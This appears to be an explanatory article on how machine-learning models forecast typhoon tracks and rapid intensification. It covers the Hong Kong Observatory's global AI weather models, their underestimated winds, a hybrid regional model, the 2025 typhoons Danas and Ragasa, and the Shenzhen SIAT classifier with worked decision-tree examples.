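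The advance was smaller than that comparison suggests. NOAA's *Paper on using machine learning to improve rapid intensification forecasts* describes the new model as better than the other guidance it was compared with, but only about as good as SHIPS. The model also depended on HWRF, since its developers trained it on three years of output from the 2018 version. Bai and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that weather agencies update their models every year, so predictors taken from a model's output may no longer mean quite what they did when a classifier was trained on them.

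## Global AI weather models at the Hong Kong Observatory, 2023 to 2025

In mid-2023, the Hong Kong Observatory began running global AI weather models, which use machine learning to forecast the weather of the whole planet 10 days or more ahead. The early machine-learning classifiers were each used to answer one question about one storm. In the global models' output, a typhoon appears only as a patch of low pressure with strong wind around it. These models have improved forecasts of where typhoons go, but they underestimate typhoon winds and generally miss rapid intensification.

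The Observatory was testing six models in real time, according to the *Activity Report 2025* (2025) of the Typhoon Committee, an intergovernmental body through which weather services in Asia and the Pacific cooperate. Chinese teams built four of them: Pangu-Weather (Huawei), FengWu (the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners), FuXi (Fudan University) and FengQing (the National Meteorological Centre and Tsinghua University). The other two are GraphCast (Google DeepMind) and Aurora (Microsoft). The Observatory also runs AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Feng reports that FengWu-GHR, a high-resolution version of FengWu launched in 2024, extended the useful range of forecasts by 12 hours, to 11.25 days.

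### How a global AI model makes a forecast

A global AI weather model is a neural network that estimates the next state of the atmosphere from how weather developed in the past, whereas a physics-based model calculates it from equations. Training a neural network to do this requires decades of data without gaps, but measurements have many gaps, especially over the ocean. Developers therefore use a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. A weather centre makes one by running a single physics-based model through past decades and repeatedly correcting it with observations from the time. The model fills in the places where nobody took measurements. Most developers train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis.

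*Comparison of AI and NWP Models in Operational Severe Weather Forecasting*, by Shi, Hu and colleagues, describes how Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. The data sit on a grid with a point every 0.25 degrees, or about every 28 kilometres from north to south. Each point has four values for the surface and five for each of 13 levels above it, 69 in all. The grid has about a million points, so one snapshot of the atmosphere contains about 72 million numbers, and 39 years of hourly snapshots contain more than 24 trillion.

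During training, the network receives one snapshot and estimates a later one, for example six hours ahead. The training program compares the estimate with the reanalysis for that time and slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. It repeats this for a huge number of pairs of snapshots. The Hong Kong Observatory's *Weather Forecast Based on Artificial Intelligence* explains that training takes a lot of computing power, but that the finished model produces forecasts faster than a physics-based one.

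The network starts each forecast from the current state of the atmosphere. ERA5 is not available in real time, so the Observatory uses ECMWF's operational analysis, the centre's best estimate of that state. The analysis combines the latest observations with a short forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model, so the Observatory's AI forecasts still depend on a physics-based system for their starting point.

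The network then forecasts in steps, using each output as the next input. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Errors accumulate with every step, so the forecasting program takes as few as possible. A 31-hour forecast takes three steps (24 + 6 + 1) instead of 31 one-hour steps, and a five-day forecast takes five 24-hour steps.

At this stage the forecast is a set of global maps, and a separate tracking program has to find the storm in them. Shi and colleagues placed the centre where a pressure surface about 1.5 kilometres up was lowest, and took the strongest surface wind within 500 kilometres of it as the storm's intensity. The Observatory uses a tracker from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), which also measures how far the strong winds extend. The Typhoon Committee found that two agencies could run the same AI model from the same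 starting data and get substantially different typhoon forecasts, perhaps because they prepared the data or tracked the storm differently.

### From trials to operational use

The Observatory began running AI models in real time in mid-2023, according to *Applications of Artificial Intelligence Models in Weather Forecasting* (Lai, 2025). It turns their output into weather charts, typhoon tracks and local forecasts of temperature and wind, and uses statistical and machine-learning methods to correct each model's recurring errors.

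The public can see some of this output on Earth Weather, a section of the Observatory's website with maps of computer forecasts. The Observatory has been adding AI products there since 2023, according to *How to Interpret Computer Model Weather Forecasts?* (Leung and Ho, 2025). Its additions in 2024 included AIFS (Hong Kong Observatory's review of 2024). In June 2025 it added FengWu's 15-day forecasts for the surface and higher in the atmosphere (Leung, 2025, *More computer model forecast products available on "Earth Weather"*). By October 2025, visitors could compare 15-day forecasts from five models, some AI and some physics-based.

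In 2025, the Observatory also began using several AI models operationally to forecast typhoon tracks. Its forecasters combine these tracks with those from physics-based models in a multi-model ensemble. This helps because the models' errors partly cancel. If one model puts a storm 100 kilometres too far north and another puts it 60 kilometres too far south, their average is 20 kilometres too far north.

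The Japan Meteorological Agency tested such combinations on all western North Pacific storms from 2021 to 2024, using four physics-based models and three AI models. It found that averages combining both kinds of model were more accurate than averages of AI models alone, probably because the two kinds make different errors, so more of their errors cancel.

The Observatory is also testing an ensemble version of FuXi, which gives probabilities for a typhoon's track. Each run of a physics-based ensemble needs a full simulation, which takes a lot of computing power. AI runs need far less, so the Observatory can do many more of them.

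Forecasters still choose among the models' results. According to Lai, they consider how each model has done in the past, whether its successive forecasts agree, and how well it matches current observations. They then adjust the forecast for Hong Kong's terrain and climate.

### Nineteen AI forecasts of the 2024 season

After the Observatory hosted a workshop in May 2024, the Typhoon Committee set up a team of experts on AI in typhoon forecasting. The team's first large task was to compare 19 sets of AI forecasts for the 2024 season in the western North Pacific. The forecasts came from five weather services, which used different combinations of AI model, starting data and tracking method.

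| Weather service | AI models | Source of starting data | How it found the storm | Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong Observatory | FengWu, FuXi, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather | ECMWF | GFDL tracker | 4 |
| China Meteorological Administration | FengQing | ECMWF | Lowest pressure | 1 |
| Shanghai Meteorological Service | FengWu, FuXi | ECMWF | Pressure, rotation and vertical structure | 2 |
| Japan Meteorological Agency | AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather | Its own global model | Lowest pressure | 3 |
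| Korea Meteorological Administration | FourCastNet, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather | ECMWF, Korean and UK models | GFDL tracker | 9 |

The Korean agency scored the forecasts against the Japanese best track, at lead times of up to 120 hours. It scored wind forecasts from only 17 sets, because the two sets from Shanghai had too little wind data. Only the Japanese forecasts were not produced in real time during the season.

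Five sets of AI forecasts had consistently smaller track errors than the rest: FengWu and FuXi from both Hong Kong and Shanghai, and one of the Korean GraphCast sets. All five started from ECMWF data. The Korean agency then compared a selection of the AI forecasts with the official forecasts of five agencies and with two physics-based models, one from ECMWF and one from Japan. The AI group had the smallest average track error, and its advantage grew at longer lead times.

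That comparison somewhat favours AI, because the Korean agency picked the best AI set from each service after seeing the results, while the official forecasts were the ones forecasters had issued. The comparison also covers only one season, and one storm, Typhoon Shanshan, accounted for much of the error at long lead times. By the fifth day of the forecast, all the AI models moved storms too fast on average.

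Lai reports similar results from the Observatory's own verification for 2024. The AI models forecast large-scale weather patterns up to 10 days ahead about as well as physics-based models or slightly better, and their typhoon track errors were generally smaller. But their average track error five days ahead was 300 to 400 kilometres. Yagi's and Saola's closest distances to Hong Kong differed by about that much, and the two storms affected the city very differently. Five days ahead, forecasters can use the AI models to warn that a typhoon may come near, but usually not to predict which warning signal the city will need.

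The intensity forecasts were much worse. In the Typhoon Committee's comparison, every AI model underestimated wind speeds on average. AIFS, run from Japanese data, did so by the least. The official forecasts and the physics-based models also tended to underestimate them, but often by less than half as much. The AI models showed some ability to forecast weakening but did not capture rapid intensification.

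In these average errors, a forecast 20 knots too strong cancels one 20 knots too weak, so a small average does not prove that the individual forecasts were good. However, the Observatory's verification supports the same conclusion, as Lai found that the AI models' intensity errors in 2024 were generally larger than those of physics-based models at all lead times.

### Why the winds come out too weak

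Shi and colleagues checked Pangu-Weather's forecasts for 13 typhoons and tropical storms from 2023. The Guangdong Meteorological Observatory, across the border from Hong Kong, has run the model since May of that year. The team ran it from ECMWF data and from the starting data of the US Global Forecast System (GFS), and compared its forecasts with those of the physics-based ECMWF and GFS models. The table gives average errors regardless of direction.

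| Forecast | Track error, 24 h | Track error, 72 h | Track error, 120 h | Wind error, 24 h | Wind error, 72 h | Wind error, 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based model | 50 km | 150 km | 325 km | 9.5 m/s | 10.0 m/s | 10.5 m/s |
| GFS physics-based model | 59 km | 153 km | 314 km | 6.1 m/s | 7.8 m/s | 9.0 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather from ECMWF data | 50 km | 136 km | 299 km | 14.4 m/s | 16.5 m/s | 17.5 m/s |
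| Pangu-Weather from GFS data | 73 km | 160 km | 362 km | 14.0 m/s | 16.2 m/s | 16.9 m/s |

Pangu's track forecasts depended heavily on its starting data. It was more accurate than ECMWF's own model at every lead time from 36 hours on when it started from ECMWF data, but less accurate than the GFS at every lead time when it started from GFS data. A good part of the AI models' success with tracks therefore comes from the quality of ECMWF's analysis, which every AI model in Hong Kong's 2024 entry also used.

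Better starting data made almost no difference to Pangu's wind forecasts. With data from either source, its wind error after one day was about 14 m/s, more than double that of the GFS. The storms' average wind was about 35 m/s. The weakness must therefore come mainly from the model itself or its training.

For storms with winds above 51 m/s, Pangu's forecasts levelled off at about 30 m/s (108 km/h), which is below typhoon strength. This limit makes rapid intensification nearly impossible to forecast from the model's raw winds, because a rise of 15 m/s in a day can appear only when a storm starts at about 15 m/s or less. Yagi's wind rose from 25 to 58 m/s in its first burst, so all but about 5 m/s of that rise was above Pangu's limit.

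One cause is the grid, whose points are some 28 kilometres apart, so the narrow ring of extreme wind in the eyewall blends with the weaker wind on both sides. Some detail is lost before the forecast begins, because the Guangdong forecasters had to reduce ECMWF's surface data, which have a point every 0.1 degrees, to Pangu's coarser grid. To test whether a finer grid would help, researchers in Japan used ECMWF's software to build an AI model with extra detail around Japan, and it could reproduce very strong typhoons.

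The training data also underestimate the strongest winds. ERA5 comes from a physics-based model with a coarse grid, and Shi and colleagues found that its winds level off at about 35 m/s in the strongest storms. Even a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would show a 51 m/s typhoon at about 35 m/s, which accounts for roughly 16 of the 21 m/s by which Pangu would fall short. The strongest storms are also rare in the record, so a network has few examples to learn from.

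Most of the rest probably comes from how developers score a network during training. Suppose a storm is equally likely to have winds of 20 or 50 m/s tomorrow, and the training program penalises the square of the error. A forecast of 50 is right half the time and 30 m/s out the other half, so its average penalty is (0 + 900) ÷ 2 = 450. A forecast of 35 is always 15 m/s out, so its penalty is 225. The network therefore gets a better score by forecasting 35, a wind speed that will not occur. The same problem kept the SHIPS regression from forecasting rapid intensification. Some developers penalise the absolute error instead, but this favours the middle of the possible outcomes and so also discourages extreme forecasts.

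Averaging can weaken a forecast storm even when the storm's strength is certain. If the eyewall could pass over either of two towns, the best-scoring forecast gives both a moderate wind and shows the storm's full strength nowhere. Uncertainty about position grows with time, which would explain why Pangu's wind error rises from 14.4 m/s on the first day to 17.5 m/s on the fifth.

The structure of Pangu's forecast storms fits this explanation. Shi and colleagues examined Typhoon Mawar, which became a super typhoon in May 2023. Pangu and the physics-based models forecast similar amounts of water vapour flowing into the storm, so the supply of energy around it looked about right. But Pangu's warm core was too weak and too smooth. The forecast winds were too strong in the calm eye and too weak in the ring around it, as expected if the model had blurred the two together.

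Lai compares the near-surface winds that different models forecast around Hong Kong as Super Typhoon Saola passed in 2023. Physics-based models from Europe, the United States and Japan forecast storm to hurricane force winds (88 km/h or more), while Pangu forecast only strong to gale force winds (41 to 87 km/h). Saola brought storm to hurricane force winds to many parts of the city. Taken at face value, winds in Pangu's range would call for a No. 3 or No. 8 signal, while hurricane force winds call for No. 10. The Observatory's explainer on AI forecasting uses Saola as its example of how well Pangu can forecast a storm's track.

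### The Observatory's hybrid model

The Observatory chose to combine a global AI model with a regional physics-based one, whereas some weather services correct AI wind forecasts statistically. *Towards Skillful Tropical Cyclone Forecasting by AI-Model-Driven High-Resolution Regional Coupled Model*, a 2025 paper by Lai, He, Chan and colleagues, describes the method.

A regional model covers only part of the globe, so it can use a much finer grid, but it needs outside data on the wind, heat and moisture that cross its edges. Forecasters usually take these data from a global physics-based model, but the Observatory's system takes them from a global AI model. The AI model, which forecasts large-scale winds well, determines the winds that steer the typhoon, and the regional model computes the inner core from physical equations. The regional model is also coupled to the sea, so the simulated storm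 can cool the water below it and lose some of its energy supply.

The Typhoon Committee reports that the hybrid captured Yagi's rapid intensification well, with only a minor error in the short term. By comparison, no run of the Shanghai regional system that started 12 or 24 hours before Yagi's burst produced the full rapid intensification. But Yagi is one storm, and it is known to have intensified rapidly, so this test can show that the hybrid is able to produce rapid intensification but not how often it gives false alarms. A model that forecast strengthening for every storm over warm water would also have done well on Yagi. The Observatory would need to run the hybrid on many storms, including ones that strengthened slowly, to estimate how often its forecasts of rapid intensification are right.

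Feeding AI output into a physics-based model can also cause errors. Ge (2026), in *Ensemble Experiments in an AI-NWP Coupled Framework*, used Pangu-Weather and FuXi to drive WRF, a widely used regional model, for one typhoon. Pangu's output suited WRF better than FuXi's. But the AI data at the edges of WRF's area contained too much energy in small weather features and too little in large ones. The excess spread to larger features in WRF and eventually overwhelmed the small random differences meant to separate the ensemble runs. Ge concludes that the data at the edges need to follow physical constraints more closely. Hong Kong uses a different regional model, which may not react the same way, but any system that relies on AI for its steering winds needs to be checked for the same problem.

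The hybrid also loses some of the speed that makes AI models attractive, because the regional part has to solve the equations on a fine grid. The Observatory still uses the hybrid's real-time forecasts as part of its typhoon guidance. It has been testing a version of Pangu-Weather that its staff retrained for higher resolution.

### Danas and Ragasa, 2025

The first typhoon season with AI models in operational use was busy, with 27 named storms in the western North Pacific. In an account of that year at the Observatory, Choy and colleagues found that the AI models had smaller track errors than selected physics-based global models. The AI forecasts also settled on the actual track earlier and changed less from one run to the next. This consistency is useful in itself because people find it hard to prepare if the forecast moves a storm towards the city one day and away from it the next. The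 evaluation covered only that season's storms in the Observatory's area.

Severe Typhoon Danas, in early July, was the clearest example. It entered the South China Sea, turned sharply towards Taiwan and later turned sharply again over the East China Sea. On 30 June, five days before the storm became strong enough to be named, most models forecast that it would form. The physics-based models forecast a track across the western North Pacific. The AI models correctly placed the storm in the South China Sea, but forecast that it would then move towards western Guangdong, well off its actual track.

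On 1 July, most of the AI models began to forecast the turn towards Taiwan, while the physics-based models still forecast that the storm would stay over the Pacific. Over the next two days, the physics-based forecasts moved closer to the actual track, and by 4 July all the models agreed. Forecasters who looked at the AI models therefore had one or two days' more notice of the turn. The Observatory supplied this case to the Typhoon Committee as an example of good practice, so it probably shows the AI models at their best. Japanese researchers found that Pangu-Weather did not solve the problem of rare cases in which many physics-based models have large track errors.

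Super Typhoon Ragasa, in September, was a harder test because Hong Kong needed good forecasts of both its track and its strength. Leung and Ho compare model forecasts from 15 September, about nine days before landfall and three days before Ragasa formed. ECMWF's physics-based model and two AI models, AIFS and FengWu, forecast an intense storm, while the others forecast a relatively weak one. The forecast tracks also differed. Some passed close to the south of Hong Kong, and others headed towards eastern Guangdong.

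Two AI models correctly indicated a strong storm, although global AI models usually underestimate peak winds. The split in the forecasts did not divide AI models from physics-based ones. Leung and Ho use the case to advise against relying on any one model beyond a few days.

Ragasa formed east of the Philippines on 18 September, where the ocean held a lot of heat and wind shear was weak. According to the Hong Kong Observatory's *Report on Super Typhoon Ragasa (2518)*, it rapidly intensified into a super typhoon by the early hours of 21 September, and its winds reached 230 km/h that night. It kept that strength into the South China Sea because its centre passed between Luzon and Taiwan without crossing much land. Neither account gives scores for how well individual models forecast the rapid intensification.

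Yang, Chen and Nie (2026) verified forecasts for the whole 2025 season, including those from six AI models and eight physics-based ones. Track errors at 24 hours were smaller than in 2024, and some were the lowest on record. Differences between the AI models' track errors grew beyond 48 hours. The physics-based models still forecast intensity better, and the AI models again underestimated wind speeds at every lead time, though by less than in 2024.

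Ragasa's strength mattered more than its track for Hong Kong's warnings. At its closest, its centre was about 120 kilometres from Hong Kong, farther away than any other storm that had required a No. 10 signal since 1946. The day before, instruments dropped from a government aircraft had measured hurricane-force winds near the surface 120 kilometres from the storm's centre. The Observatory raised the No. 10 signal at 2.40 a.m. on 24 September, when Ragasa was about 140 kilometres away, and kept it in force for 10 hours and 40 minutes. Even with a perfect track, a forecast that could not show winds above about 108 km/h, Pangu's limit in 2023, would have shown no hurricane-force winds anywhere in the storm.

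## How the Shenzhen model works

The SIAT model starts from a storm that forecasters are already following. It uses a list of measurements of the storm and its surroundings to predict, yes or no, whether the maximum sustained wind will rise by more than 10 m/s in the next 12 hours and whether it will rise by more than 15 m/s in the next 24 hours. A global AI model, by contrast, produces tens of millions of numbers at every forecast step, and a tracking program then has to find the typhoon among them.

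The model predicts only whether a typhoon will intensify rapidly, not its track or peak wind. Because it only has to learn which past storms intensified rapidly, it avoids the main weakness of global AI models, which blur the eyewall and so make typhoons too weak. *AIFS-TC* (2026) shows how large this weakness is in AIFS, one of the global models that the Observatory runs. In cases of rapid intensification, AIFS's raw wind forecasts were wrong by 71 knots (132 km/h) on average. A correction applied afterwards reduced the error to 21 knots, about the same as in the official forecasts.

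Li Qinglan's team came to study rapid intensification through local forecasting. According to *用AI预报“强台风”？* (伍, 2026), Li joined SIAT in 2011 and worked for long periods at Shenzhen's weather bureau, where the team first tried to forecast the wind and rain that typhoons bring to the city. They found that these depended most on the storm's intensity, and began studying it systematically in 2013. The team uses a yes-or-no classifier and a separate gradient-boosted model that forecasts wind speed.

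### What goes into the model

In *Influence of inner-core symmetry on tropical cyclone rapid intensification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on storms from 2005 to 2020 in the western North Pacific and the North Atlantic, and validated it on those from 2021 and 2022. They took each storm's position and intensity from best-track data, the weather around it from a reanalysis, and the symmetry of its inner core from satellite data.

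Best tracks and reanalyses do not exist yet for a storm in progress, so the team's forecasting tests used real-time storm positions and intensities from a US database and forecasts of the surrounding weather from the Global Forecast System. These inputs are less accurate than the training data. Knaff, Sampson and Strahl (2020), in *A Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification Prediction Aid*, warn that the working record kept during a storm can underestimate changes in intensity during rapid intensification, when accurate inputs are most important for the classifier.

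The four leading predictors are the recent change in the storm's wind, the vertical wind shear, the potential intensity and the Symmetric Ratio. SIAT also mentions the sea-land ratio from the team's earlier regression scheme. Neither SIAT's statement nor the paper's abstract gives the full list of predictors or the formula for the Symmetric Ratio, or mentions any special treatment of rare cases in training. For the comparable American model in *Predicting Rapid Intensification in North Atlantic and Eastern North Pacific Tropical Cyclones*, Griffin, Wimmers and Velden considered 49 inputs, seven of them satellite images or differences between images. One Pangu-Weather snapshot, by contrast, contains 72 million numbers.

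The recent wind change is useful because a storm that is already strengthening often continues to do so, but it is easy to get wrong. Knaff, Sampson and Musgrave point out in *An operational rapid intensification prediction aid (RIPA) for the western North Pacific* that a jump in the estimated wind sometimes comes from late information or from the rules of the estimation method. They therefore cap the 12-hour rise at 17.5 knots or a third of the current wind, whichever is larger.

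The US rapid intensification index measures wind shear by comparing the winds about 1.5 and 12 kilometres up, averaged over a ring 200 to 800 kilometres from the storm's centre, according to NOAA's *The predictors used in the rapid intensification (RI) index*. The ring leaves out the middle of the storm, where the typhoon's own rotation would obscure the surrounding wind. The index also uses the difference between the storm's current and potential intensity.

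This gap is large for a weak storm and small for a strong one, so it carries much of the same information as the current wind. When Knaff and colleagues removed the effect of the gap, they found that below about 80 knots, stronger storms tended to strengthen more, while above 80 knots the relationship was slightly reversed. A linear formula can't represent this reversal, so they stopped counting any wind above 75 knots. A decision tree can find such a turning point by itself, because it can treat storms above and below a threshold differently.

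### Why an even ring of cloud matters

Li explains in SIAT's statement that a typhoon's inner core usually forms a highly symmetric ring before rapid intensification, and that a more symmetric core makes rapid intensification more likely. 刘 (2026) puts this more simply in the Shenzhen Evening News article *台风眼越圆，越可能快速增强 国内首个24小时台风快速增强预报模型上线*, saying that the rounder the eye, the more likely the typhoon is to intensify rapidly. But an eye typically appears in infrared images only once winds reach about 80 knots (148 km/h), and many storms, including Yagi, begin to intensify rapidly before they are that strong. In such storms, a symmetry index has to be calculated from the cloud around the centre.

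As thunderstorms heat the core, the air that flows in near the sea surface spins faster on its way to the centre, like a skater pulling in her arms. Heating that is stronger on one side can be split into an even part, the average around the circle, and an uneven part, which is above that average on one side and below it on the other. The effects of the uneven part on the storm's average wind largely cancel. Miyamoto and Takemi (2015), in *A Triggering Mechanism for Rapid Intensification of Tropical Cyclones*, cite earlier experiments by Nolan and others in which the even part caused most of the increase in wind speed and the uneven part had only a small effect. They also cite a finding that heating is much more effective inside the ring of strongest wind than outside it.

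Miyamoto and Takemi simulated a storm over a sea at 27°C with no wind shear, starting from a weak vortex with winds of 12 m/s. They measured its symmetry on a scale where 1 is a perfectly circular storm. The value fell to about 0.3 as scattered thunderstorms developed, then rose to about 0.8 by hour 93. Rapid intensification began 12 hours later, when a ring of cloud just inside the radius of strongest wind replaced the separate thunderstorms.

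The delay fits an explanation from their earlier work. As the rotation becomes more symmetric, air near the surface stays in the core for longer and picks up more heat and moisture from the sea. A ring of thunderstorms then releases this stored energy. The simulation left out wind shear, a major cause of lopsided storms in nature, so it shows how a symmetric storm can intensify rapidly but not how often a lopsided one does.

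Satellite surveys of real storms mostly support this. Alvey, Zipser and Zawislak (2016), in *Precipitation Properties Observed during Tropical Cyclone Intensity Change*, examined 17 years of microwave measurements, which can detect rain beneath the cloud tops, and found that storms that strengthened faster had more symmetric rain beforehand. *Relating Tropical Cyclone Intensification Rate to Precipitation and Convective Features* reports a similar pattern for storms worldwide from 1998 to 2013, except among major hurricanes (winds of about 178 km/h or more). In that group, the rapid intensifiers had more lopsided rain than the slow ones.

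Symmetry can also be a useful predictor without causing intensification. An even ring is a sign that wind shear is not disrupting the storm much. A classifier can use that sign even when the shear forecast is wrong.

### Reading symmetry from a satellite image

Infrared sensors on satellites measure radiation from cloud tops, which scientists convert into a "brightness temperature". Air generally gets colder with height, so colder cloud tops are higher and usually belong to deeper thunderstorms. The SIAT paper lists brightness temperature among its keywords, so the Symmetric Ratio probably uses infrared satellite images.

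*Identifying Distributional Differences in Convective Evolution Prior to Rapid Intensification* (2021) summarises such an image by averaging the temperature T around a circle at each distance r from the storm's centre:

T̄(r) = (1 ÷ 2π) ∫ T(r, θ) dθ,

where θ is the direction from the centre and the integral runs once around the circle. The differences from this average measure the asymmetry. In the invented example below, three storms each have eight temperature readings on a circle 60 kilometres from the centre. The spread is the standard deviation.

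| Storm | N | NE | E | SE | S | SW | W | NW | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | −70 | −72 | −68 | −71 | −69 | −70 | −72 | −68 | −70°C | 1.5°C |
| One-sided | −85 | −85 | −80 | −70 | −55 | −55 | −60 | −70 | −70°C | 11.7°C |
| Patchy | −82 | −58 | −82 | −58 | −82 | −58 | −82 | −58 | −70°C | 12.0°C |

All three storms have the same average, so measuring the amount of deep cloud would not distinguish them. The spread clearly distinguishes the even storm from the other two, but it is almost the same for the one-sided and patchy storms.

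The American aid RIPA also uses a standard deviation, but takes it over all the cloud between 100 and 300 kilometres from the centre, which is outside the inner core of most storms. The standard deviation also includes any difference between the nearer and farther cloud, so even a perfectly circular storm can score poorly. An index that measures the inner core directly could avoid both problems, and Zhang and colleagues present the Symmetric Ratio as a new measure of inner-core symmetry.

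Two American guidance tables from September 2025 show why symmetry alone is not enough. CIRA's *Rapid Intensification Guidance WP242025* (2025) covers a storm east of the Philippines that was almost certainly Ragasa, and its *Rapid Intensification Guidance WP252025* (2025) covers a storm farther north-east a day later.

| | First storm, 20 September | Second storm, 21 September |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of cloud-top temperature | 10°C | 10°C |
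| Current wind | 65 knots | 125 knots |
| Wind change over the previous 12 hours | +20 knots | +30 knots |
| Room to strengthen, 6 hours ahead | 100 knots | 35 knots |
| Heat content of the upper ocean, 6 hours ahead | 117 kJ/cm² | 26 kJ/cm² |
| Probability of a 30-knot rise in 24 hours | 91% | 0% |

The two storms had the same symmetry score, and the second had recently strengthened faster. But it was already close to its maximum possible intensity and was moving over water with little heat left to fuel it.

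### Storms that strengthen while lopsided

Some storms intensify rapidly before their cloud forms a ring. Liu, Wang and Zhao used coastal radar to follow Typhoon Meranti through the Taiwan Strait in September 2010 (*Asymmetric Inner-Core Structure and its Impact on Rapid Intensification*, 2022). When rapid intensification began, the wind shear was 11 m/s and the storm's rain formed a crescent on one side of the centre. Twelve hours later the shear had dropped below 3 m/s, and the eyewall closed into a ring over the following hours.

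Liu and colleagues conclude that Meranti strengthened more in its lopsided stage than in its symmetric one. In their radar-based analysis, its wind speed rose by 15 m/s in the first 12 hours and by 4 m/s in the next 12. But the analysis's starting wind speed was 7 m/s lower than the official Chinese record's, because the storm was small and still far from the radars. The official record shows rises of 8 and 7 m/s. In both, at least half of the strengthening happened while the storm was lopsided, so a forecaster who waited for an even ring would have been half a day late. Liu and colleagues call the case infrequent.

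The kind of asymmetry seems to matter. In *Diagnosing Tropical Cyclone Intensity Variations from the Surface Wind Field Evolution*, Vinour, Jullien and Mouche ran seven detailed simulations of real storms and examined the ring of strongest wind near the sea surface. Small irregularities all around the ring increased five to six hours before rapid intensification. Storms tended to weaken when the asymmetry was concentrated on one or two sides. In the invented example, the patchy storm would therefore be a better candidate for strengthening than the one-sided storm, although their spreads are nearly equal. When a classifier was also given this information and how sharply the wind changed with distance from the centre, it became at least 11% better at telling strengthening from weakening, reaching about 75% correct. These winds were simulated, though, and cloud tops may not show the same pattern.

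One-sided asymmetry may also help determine when a storm starts to strengthen. Feng and Wu (2025, *Importance of Initial Vortex Wavenumber-1 Asymmetries to Tropical Cyclone Intensification*) found in idealised simulations that a storm began to intensify only once its one-sided asymmetry, which is closely linked to the storm's tilt, had lined up in a particular way with the main circulation. Wu also co-wrote the SIAT paper. Callaghan (2017, *Asymmetric Inner Core Convection Leading to Tropical Cyclone Intensification*) criticises forecasters' reliance on infrared symmetry as a predictor.

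These results are compatible with the physics of the even ring. A strong burst of thunderstorms on one side still raises the average heating around the circle, and that average drives most of the strengthening. The SIAT model can allow for this to some extent, because it uses symmetry together with other predictors. It could learn that a lopsided storm with fast recent strengthening is still dangerous, but only if the training record has enough storms like Meranti.

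A single symmetry number also discards most of the information in the image. Griffin and colleagues trained a neural network on whole infrared images and concluded that the patterns in them gave better warning 12 to 24 hours ahead than the single-number measures then in use. However, *Multi-Resolution Analysis of the Convective Structure of Tropical Cyclones* (2025) argues that forecasters find it hard to learn from such networks because they do not show which physical feature led to a forecast. A forecaster can check a symmetry index against the satellite image by eye.

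### Four ways to use decision trees

The ensemble combines a decision tree, a random forest, AdaBoost and LightGBM (Du, 2026, *China launches first operational 24-hour typhoon rapid intensification forecast model*). All four use decision trees but build or combine them differently. The ten training cases in the table are invented, and rapid intensification is much more common in them than in reality.

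| Case | Wind change, past 12 hours | Wind shear | Spread of cloud-top temperature | Rapid intensification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 m/s | 4 m/s | 3°C | yes |
| B | +4 m/s | 6 m/s | 5°C | yes |
| C | +5 m/s | 5 m/s | 4°C | yes |
| D | +1 m/s | 11 m/s | 3°C | no |
| E | +2 m/s | 10 m/s | 4°C | no |
| F | +1 m/s | 5 m/s | 12°C | no |
| G | +2 m/s | 4 m/s | 10°C | no |
| H | +6 m/s | 10 m/s | 11°C | no |
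| I | +5 m/s | 12 m/s | 13°C | no |
| J | 0 m/s | 13 m/s | 14°C | no |

A new storm, K, has strengthened by 5 m/s in 12 hours, has a spread of 4°C and faces shear of 9 m/s. Two of its three measurements look favourable.

A **decision tree** is a series of yes-or-no questions. The training program tries every threshold for every predictor and keeps the question that leaves the two groups least mixed. A common measure of mixing is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes cases in a group. For all ten cases, it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Asking whether the spread is below 7.5°C puts A to E in one group, with a value of 0.48, and five no cases in the other, with a value of 0. This lowers the average to 0.24. Asking next whether the shear is below 8 m/s separates the yes cases A, B and C from the no cases D and E.

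This tree's output for K is no because K's shear is too strong. A second question about recent wind change would have separated A to E equally well, but the output for K would then have been yes. A single tree is easy for forecasters to follow, but small chance differences in the training data can change its output.

A **random forest** reduces this problem by growing hundreds of trees and taking their majority vote. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the cases, with some repeated and others left out, and each question in it can use only a random few of the predictors. Some trees will therefore classify K by its shear and others by its recent strengthening. If 45 of 100 trees vote yes, the forest's answer is no.

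**AdaBoost**, short for adaptive boosting, builds very simple trees one after another, each time giving more weight to the cases that the earlier trees got wrong. All ten cases start with a weight of 0.1. Suppose the first tree uses only the spread and predicts yes for A to E, which is wrong for D and E. AdaBoost then raises the weights of D and E to 0.25 each and lowers the others to 0.0625 each, so the two mistakes now carry half of the total weight.

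The second tree tests shear, and classifies D and E correctly but F and G wrongly. After the weights are changed again, the third tree tests whether the wind has risen by at least 3 m/s, and gets only H and I wrong. Each tree's vote then counts for ½ ln((1 − e) ÷ e), where e is the weighted share of cases that tree got wrong. The three votes count for 0.69, 0.97 and 1.28. Adding the yes votes and subtracting the no votes classifies all ten cases correctly. For K the total is 0.69 − 0.97 + 1.28 = +1.00, so AdaBoost's prediction is yes.

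**LightGBM** (Light Gradient Boosting Machine) is a fast form of the gradient boosting that the team had already used for wind speed. It starts by giving every case a probability equal to the overall frequency of rapid intensification, here 30%. The error is then +0.7 for A, B and C, which did intensify rapidly, and −0.3 for the rest. LightGBM fits the first tree to these errors and moves each probability a small step in the direction the tree indicates. With a typical step size, A, B and C rise to 37% and the others fall to 27%. It fits the next tree to the remaining errors, and so on for perhaps hundreds of trees. LightGBM saves time by sorting each predictor's values into a limited number of bins, and by splitting the group where a split would reduce the error most. Suppose it ends with a probability of 55% for K, and so predicts rapid intensification.

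Boosting can fit complicated patterns, but it also gives more weight to cases that seem misclassified only because their labels are wrong. If the best track understates how much a storm strengthened by a few knots, a true case of rapid intensification can be mislabelled as a negative. AdaBoost will then keep raising that case's weight as long as its predictions disagree with the label. A random forest is less vulnerable because it does not give extra weight to difficult cases.

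### Learning from rare events

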